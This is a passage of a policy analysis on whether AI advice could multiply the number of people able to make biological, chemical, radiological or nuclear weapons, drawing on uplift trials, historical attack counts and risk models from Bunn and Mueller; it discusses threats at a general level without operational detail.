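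The tasks were substitutes for the real work, and easier in several ways. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't need to work in secret. They did the tasks separately, so nobody had to complete a whole project, and the researchers had simplified some steps. The trial is therefore evidence only about the laboratory success rate, not the operational success rate. Even as a laboratory rate, 5 or 7 percent is probably too high for a novice who wanted to make a dangerous virus.

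Novices may also be the wrong group to study. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training in biology to gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but few participants had much experience. None had a doctorate, so the trial can't test Righetti's assumption that AI would double biologists' success. Active Site suggests studying doctoral students next.

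The Active Site trial used models with their safety classifiers switched off, so it measured what the models could do rather than what help an ordinary user would get. In the Zhang study, 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards of the time. Both studies used models released before developers rated their systems as firmly above the lower threshold for biological risk.

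The most serious limitation of the Active Site trial is the age of its models. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and participants could use GPT-5 only from the fifth week. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these, and no laboratory trial of comparable size appears to have tested novices with the newer models. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI had not increased the number of people capable of an attack tenfold by mid-2025, but only weak evidence about the end of 2026.

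After learning the 2025 results, forecasters predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because the forecasters had just seen their earlier ones turn out too high. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes that AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, within the range that researchers have spent on leading biology question sets. Time and staff are scarcer than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, while developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He proposes running trials about every six months, separately from model releases, to check whether the faster written tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory.

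## Whether the argument holds for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

The headcounts, Righetti's model and the Active Site trial all concern viruses, although warnings about AI often refer to CBRN weapons as a whole. The argument fits viruses unusually well because attackers mainly lack knowledge and skill, and because a contagious virus spreads by itself, so one capable person could in principle do enormous harm. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, most attackers may lack something an AI system can't give them, such as the material, the equipment or enough of the finished product.

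The historical record also differs by weapon. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counted the events from 1990 to 2020 in START's database of ideologically motivated cases, which includes plots and threats as well as attacks.

| Weapon | Events | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 7,540 |
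| Biological | 123 | 19 | 59 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 50 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some events involved more than one kind of weapon, so they appear in more than one row. Binder's later count of known deaths is lower, but he too found that most attacks used chemicals.

### Nuclear weapons

In the spring of 1964, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear bomb using only public sources. A third joined them a year later. They had no experience with weapons. Records published by the National Security Archive (2025) show that the laboratory let them communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal an answer through a facial expression.

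Livermore's Nth Country Experiment took about three years. The physicists produced a detailed design, and James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, interprets the laboratory's summary report as saying that essentially no secrets remained in nuclear weapon design.

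All three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have done it. They also built nothing, so it didn't test the practical skill of making the parts. Frank thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than a set of blueprints.

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, would have remained the main obstacle even with a perfect design. The experiment assumed a government that could produce its own plutonium, and producing it was the largest expense. A typical estimate was $60 million for the plant, in the prices of the time, and $10 million a year to run it with several hundred employees.

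Producing weapons-grade uranium takes an industrial effort, according to a chapter on nuclear alarmism from the Cato Institute, and no terrorist group has that capacity. According to the same chapter, states are very unlikely to give a bomb or its material to a group they can't control, and all the known thefts of such uranium together fall far short of what one crude bomb needs. So as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had both a workable design and enough material, however many physicists could have managed the design.

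Ability has not been the main limit for states either. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. The Cato chapter names Canada, Italy and Norway among the many countries that could have built nuclear weapons but never tried.

Scarce material can limit both the number of capable people and the multiplier, because a fixed supply caps the total. A barrier that lets through a fixed share of people would leave the multiplier unchanged. Suppose that 1,000 groups could design a bomb but there was only enough material for two of them. If AI raised the number of groups with a design to 100,000, at most two could still build a bomb.

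### The odds of nuclear terrorism

Whether fissile material really limits the total so strictly is part of a long dispute. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumes instead that every attempt to get the material has some chance of success. In his example, two groups in the world are capable of an attempt, and each makes one in a given year with a probability of 30 percent. An attempt has a 20 percent chance of getting a bomb or its material, then a 40 percent chance of turning it into a working weapon, and then a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

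0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

At 0.6 attempts a year, this gives a 29 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack in ten years. Bunn calls these values plausible rather than measured. If the chances of getting the material and of making it work were both halved, the ten-year chance of an attack would fall to 8 percent.

His formula also shows what expertise could add. AI advice would mainly affect the 40 percent. The table's figures of 60, 97 and 32 percent are new calculations using his formula, and the other two are his.

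| Assumption | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|
| Bunn's example | 29% |
| Any group with the material can make a working bomb | 60% |
| Ten times as many groups | 97% |
| Better security for nuclear material | 14% |
| Better security, and any group with the material can make a working bomb | 32% |

Perfect expertise would make each attempt 2.5 times as likely to succeed, and better security would almost cancel the effect. AI could not raise the risk per attempt tenfold unless it also helped with the other steps. Total risk could still rise tenfold if more groups made attempts, and Bunn expects groups to try more often when they think they can succeed. But in 2006 he put the number of capable and interested groups at one or two, and thought there had probably been none before the late 1980s.

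In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) considers success vastly less likely. He lists 20 hurdles that a group would have to clear in the scenario he considers most likely. If the group had a 50% chance of clearing each one, it would succeed less than once in a million attempts. If it had a one-in-three chance at each, which he finds somewhat more realistic, its odds of success would be one in 3.5 billion.

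Mueller's result depends heavily on how he divides up the task. He says he could have split several hurdles into two or three, which at the same odds for each would have made success look far less likely even though the task was no harder. He also multiplies the odds as if the hurdles were independent, though a group skilled enough to clear ten of them would probably do better than average at the eleventh. He concedes some overlap, but replies that even a thousandfold correction would leave one chance in 3.5 million. He also cites a calculation by the analyst Michael Levi, in which half as many hurdles and an 80 percent chance at each give about a 10 percent chance of success.

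The two authors differ most about what happens after a group gets the material. Seven of Mueller's hurdles concern finding the material and getting it out of the country. With even odds at each hurdle, a group would clear all seven about once in 128 attempts, whereas Bunn puts the chance of getting the material at one in five. The group would clear the remaining 13 about once in 8,192 attempts, but Bunn gives a group with the material better than one chance in four. The experts they cite also disagree. Bunn quotes a 1977 study for the US Congress which found that a small group without access to classified literature could potentially make a crude bomb if it had the material. Mueller quotes two Swiss physicists who thought the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group".

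Only one or two of Mueller's hurdles are about making the device. If AI removed two hurdles that a group had a one-in-three chance of clearing, the group would be nine times as likely to succeed, but its chance would still be only one in 387 million. About four more hurdles exist because the plot needs a team of willing, capable and discreet specialists. If AI could replace the team and remove all six hurdles, success would be 729 times as likely, but the risk would still be negligible, at one in 4.8 million.

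Experience since then does not clearly favor either author. No terrorist has detonated a nuclear bomb in the 20 years since Bunn's article, but his example gives an even chance of no detonation over that period. The record fits less well with a higher estimate that Mueller cites. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of no such explosion in the following 19 years would have been only about one in 70.

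Small yearly risks add up over time. According to an NDU Press essay (2018), the investor Warren Buffett stopped his companies from insuring against nuclear terrorism because he thought it virtually inevitable. The essay illustrates his reasoning with a risk of 10 percent a year, at which an attack becomes almost certain over 50 years. In Bunn's example, where the risk is just over 3 percent a year, the chance over 50 years would be 82 percent. With Bunn's number of attempts and Mueller's even odds, it would be about one in 35,000.

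### Chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons all failed, but the cult made sarin, a nerve agent. Its lead chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, which Tin and colleagues take as a sign that simple chemical weapons need less education than other CBRN weapons. The cult appears to have spent about $30 million on sarin alone, according to the Cato chapter. It built a plant meant to produce thousands of kilograms a year, but an accident shut it down months before the Tokyo attack.

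In two attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, the cult killed about 20 people and injured thousands, far fewer than its leaders had planned. The Tokyo attack is an imperfect measure of what the cult could do, because the cult was rushing to act before an expected police raid. CNAS still concluded that chemical weapons are more viable for terrorists than biological ones.

Better advice might have helped the cult, which tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers. But its chemist already knew how to make the agent. Most of the cult's remaining problems were in production, safety and secrecy, and it had not solved them by spending money.

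Chemical weapons differ greatly in how hard they are to acquire. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) describes a range from household products, through industrial chemicals that many plants hold, to nerve agents and their main ingredients, which are extremely hard to get. It also calls the technical barriers to making nerve agents "extremely high". Federal agencies told the report's committee that terrorists mostly misuse industrial chemicals when an opportunity arises. Most publicly reported US plots were unsuccessful, and those that the FBI and its partners stopped typically involved industrial chemicals rather than agents such as sarin.

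AI can't greatly increase the number of people able to misuse a common toxic product, because that number is already enormous. AI could help more with nerve agents, but an attacker also needs materials and equipment.

Many more people have the relevant training than have ever attempted an attack. No reliable worldwide count of trained chemists seems to exist, but one million is a deliberately low guess. Tin and colleagues list 20 events in 31 years in which sarin was the intended weapon. Even if a trained chemist had been behind every one, that would be only one event a year for every 1.5 million chemists. If there are more than one million chemists, the rate would be lower.

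This comparison is better evidence that willing attackers are scarce than the similar comparison for biologists, because Aum showed that a private group can make a nerve agent. But it doesn't separate people who never wanted to attack from those who couldn't get the materials.

The number of chemical attacks also hasn't followed the supply of chemists. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) reports 353 incidents from the Global Terrorism Database, which is also compiled from public reports. The yearly number peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five by 2020 and 2021. Almost half of the incidents in the Middle East and North Africa took place in 2016 and 2017, when the Islamic State was fighting in Iraq and Syria. The number of people with chemistry degrees can't have risen and fallen like that.

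### Controls and quantity

Precursors are the ingredients from which people make a chemical. Governments restrict trade in some of them, require companies to report what they hold, and set security rules for chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has more than 190 member states, also bans chemical weapons themselves. These controls work the same way whether or not a buyer knows how to use the precursors.

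Controls can also reduce the multiplier, because they probably stop a larger share of newcomers than of professionals. A working chemist may have an employer, a laboratory and an ordinary reason to order a restricted chemical, all of which a novice with an AI adviser lacks.

This protection has gaps. The National Academies report says that the legal authority for the main US security program for chemical plants had expired, and that Congress hadn't renewed it by the time of writing. It recommends replacing hazardous chemicals with safer ones where possible, which would leave less to steal. It also notes that chemists have identified more than 200 million substances, too many for any government to monitor.

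Chemical weapons are also limited by quantity, unlike contagious viruses. A chemical doesn't reproduce, so an attacker who wants to hurt ten times as many people generally needs much more of it. AI can give a million users the same knowledge at almost no cost, but each attacker still has to obtain the material. Larger quantities also require more ingredients, equipment and space, which are harder to hide.

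The average chemical event in Tin and colleagues' count killed about two people, though a few killed many more. If AI increased the number of such events tenfold and the average death toll stayed the same, about 2,800 more people would die over a decade. That would be serious, but a different kind of danger from a pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that risk rises in proportion to the number of potential attackers, but only for pandemics that kill millions, and few chemical attackers could do harm on that scale.

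### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind is the "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives. Hospitals and industry already use radioactive material, so attackers don't have to produce it, and access to it matters more than scientific expertise. Tin and colleagues consider such a weapon much more plausible than a terrorist nuclear bomb, and report that many experts want to replace the most dangerous medical sources with safer technology.

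If a lack of expertise isn't what stops people, making expertise easier to get can't multiply the number of attackers by much. Guards, locks and safer machines reduce the number of people who can get the material, however good the advice they have.

Experts usually expect few immediate deaths, because spreading the material over a larger area also dilutes it. The 57 radiological events in the table caused no deaths and 50 injuries. Mueller adds that official limits for contaminated areas are very cautious. Under the US standard he describes, an area counts as contaminated if living there continuously for 40 years would add one chance in 10,000 of getting cancer. For a person whose risk of dying from cancer is otherwise 20 percent, that is like raising it to 20.01 percent.

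Concentrated radioactive sources can still injure or kill people close to them, and an attack can do serious damage even if it kills few people. Mueller estimates that an affected area could take two to ten years to return to normal safety standards without active cleaning. Fear, evacuation and lost business might do more harm than the radiation. A count of potential attackers that treats a radiological weapon as equal to a contagious virus leaves out the difference in the harm they can do.

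### Whether AI could weaken the material barriers

The paper on the WMDP benchmark warned that some kinds of knowledge help people get past material barriers. According to the National Academies report, people can in theory make any chemical from readily available ingredients, but in practice this can be very difficult. Where expertise can replace a scarce ingredient, an AI system that supplies that expertise also weakens the material barrier.

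AI might also suggest weapons that existing controls don't cover. Tin and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system took less than six hours to generate molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. They warn that lists of controlled chemicals might miss such substances. But someone would still have to make the molecule, find out whether it worked and produce enough of it. Trained chemists are best able to do that, so the danger is partly one of more harmful weapons rather than more attackers.

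The same argument is weaker for nuclear and radiological weapons. No chemical shortcut replaces fissile material, and guards and locks work whether or not the science is secret. AI might still help a group plan, communicate or deceive people. In Bunn's example, doubling the chance of getting the material would raise the ten-year risk from 29 to 51 percent, nearly as much as perfect bomb-making expertise would. This illustrates how much material security matters, but it isn't evidence that AI can help a group get the material.

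Written tests can't establish whether the argument holds for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the *Threshold Exceedance Framework* study, biological weapons caused the least concern of the four kinds. AI may well improve a plan for a nuclear or radiological attack more than it improves a plan for a biological one, but the planner would still need the radioactive material.

### What a combined multiplier hides

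The main limits on attackers differ so much that one number can't describe them all.

| Weapon | What mainly limits attackers | How much better advice alone could enlarge the capable pool |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous virus | Knowledge and laboratory skill | Possibly a lot |
| Nerve agent | Technical skill, controlled materials and quantity | Somewhat |
| Common toxic chemical | Willingness and quantity | Very little |
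| Radiological weapon | Access to a source | Very little |
| Nuclear weapon | Fissile material | Hardly at all without the material |

The ratings in the last column are judgments, and the rating for viruses depends on how much practical skill AI can teach. An invented example shows the effect of adding the groups together. It assumes that nobody belongs to more than one.

| Weapon | Capable before AI | Capable with AI | Multiplier |
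|---|---|---|---|
| Common toxic chemical | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 1.1 |
| Dangerous virus | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Radiological weapon | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Nuclear weapon | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| All CBRN weapons | 1,011,000 | 1,201,000 | 1.2 |

The combined multiplier of 1.2 is misleadingly low, because ten times as many people could now make a dangerous virus. Quoting the tenfold figure for all CBRN weapons would be just as misleading, because it would suggest ten times as many potential nuclear attackers when there are none. If a single group did get enough fissile material, the increase from zero to one would matter a great deal, but no multiplier could express it.

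Historical data and forecasts can also cover different weapons, even when both are labelled CBRN. Chemicals caused about 98 percent of the deaths that Tin and colleagues counted, while the forecasts of a tenfold increase are about viruses. A low death toll from past CBRN attacks is therefore only weak evidence against a pandemic, and the pandemic forecasts give no reason to expect more chemical attacks.

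Broad labels can also make predictions almost impossible to disprove. In 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress warned that, unless governments acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a "weapon of mass destruction" somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Mueller objects that a chemical or biological attack that killed hardly anyone could have fulfilled the forecast. US law defines "weapon of mass destruction" so broadly that a court convicted an Illinois man of attempting to use one after he bought fake hand grenades from an FBI informant.
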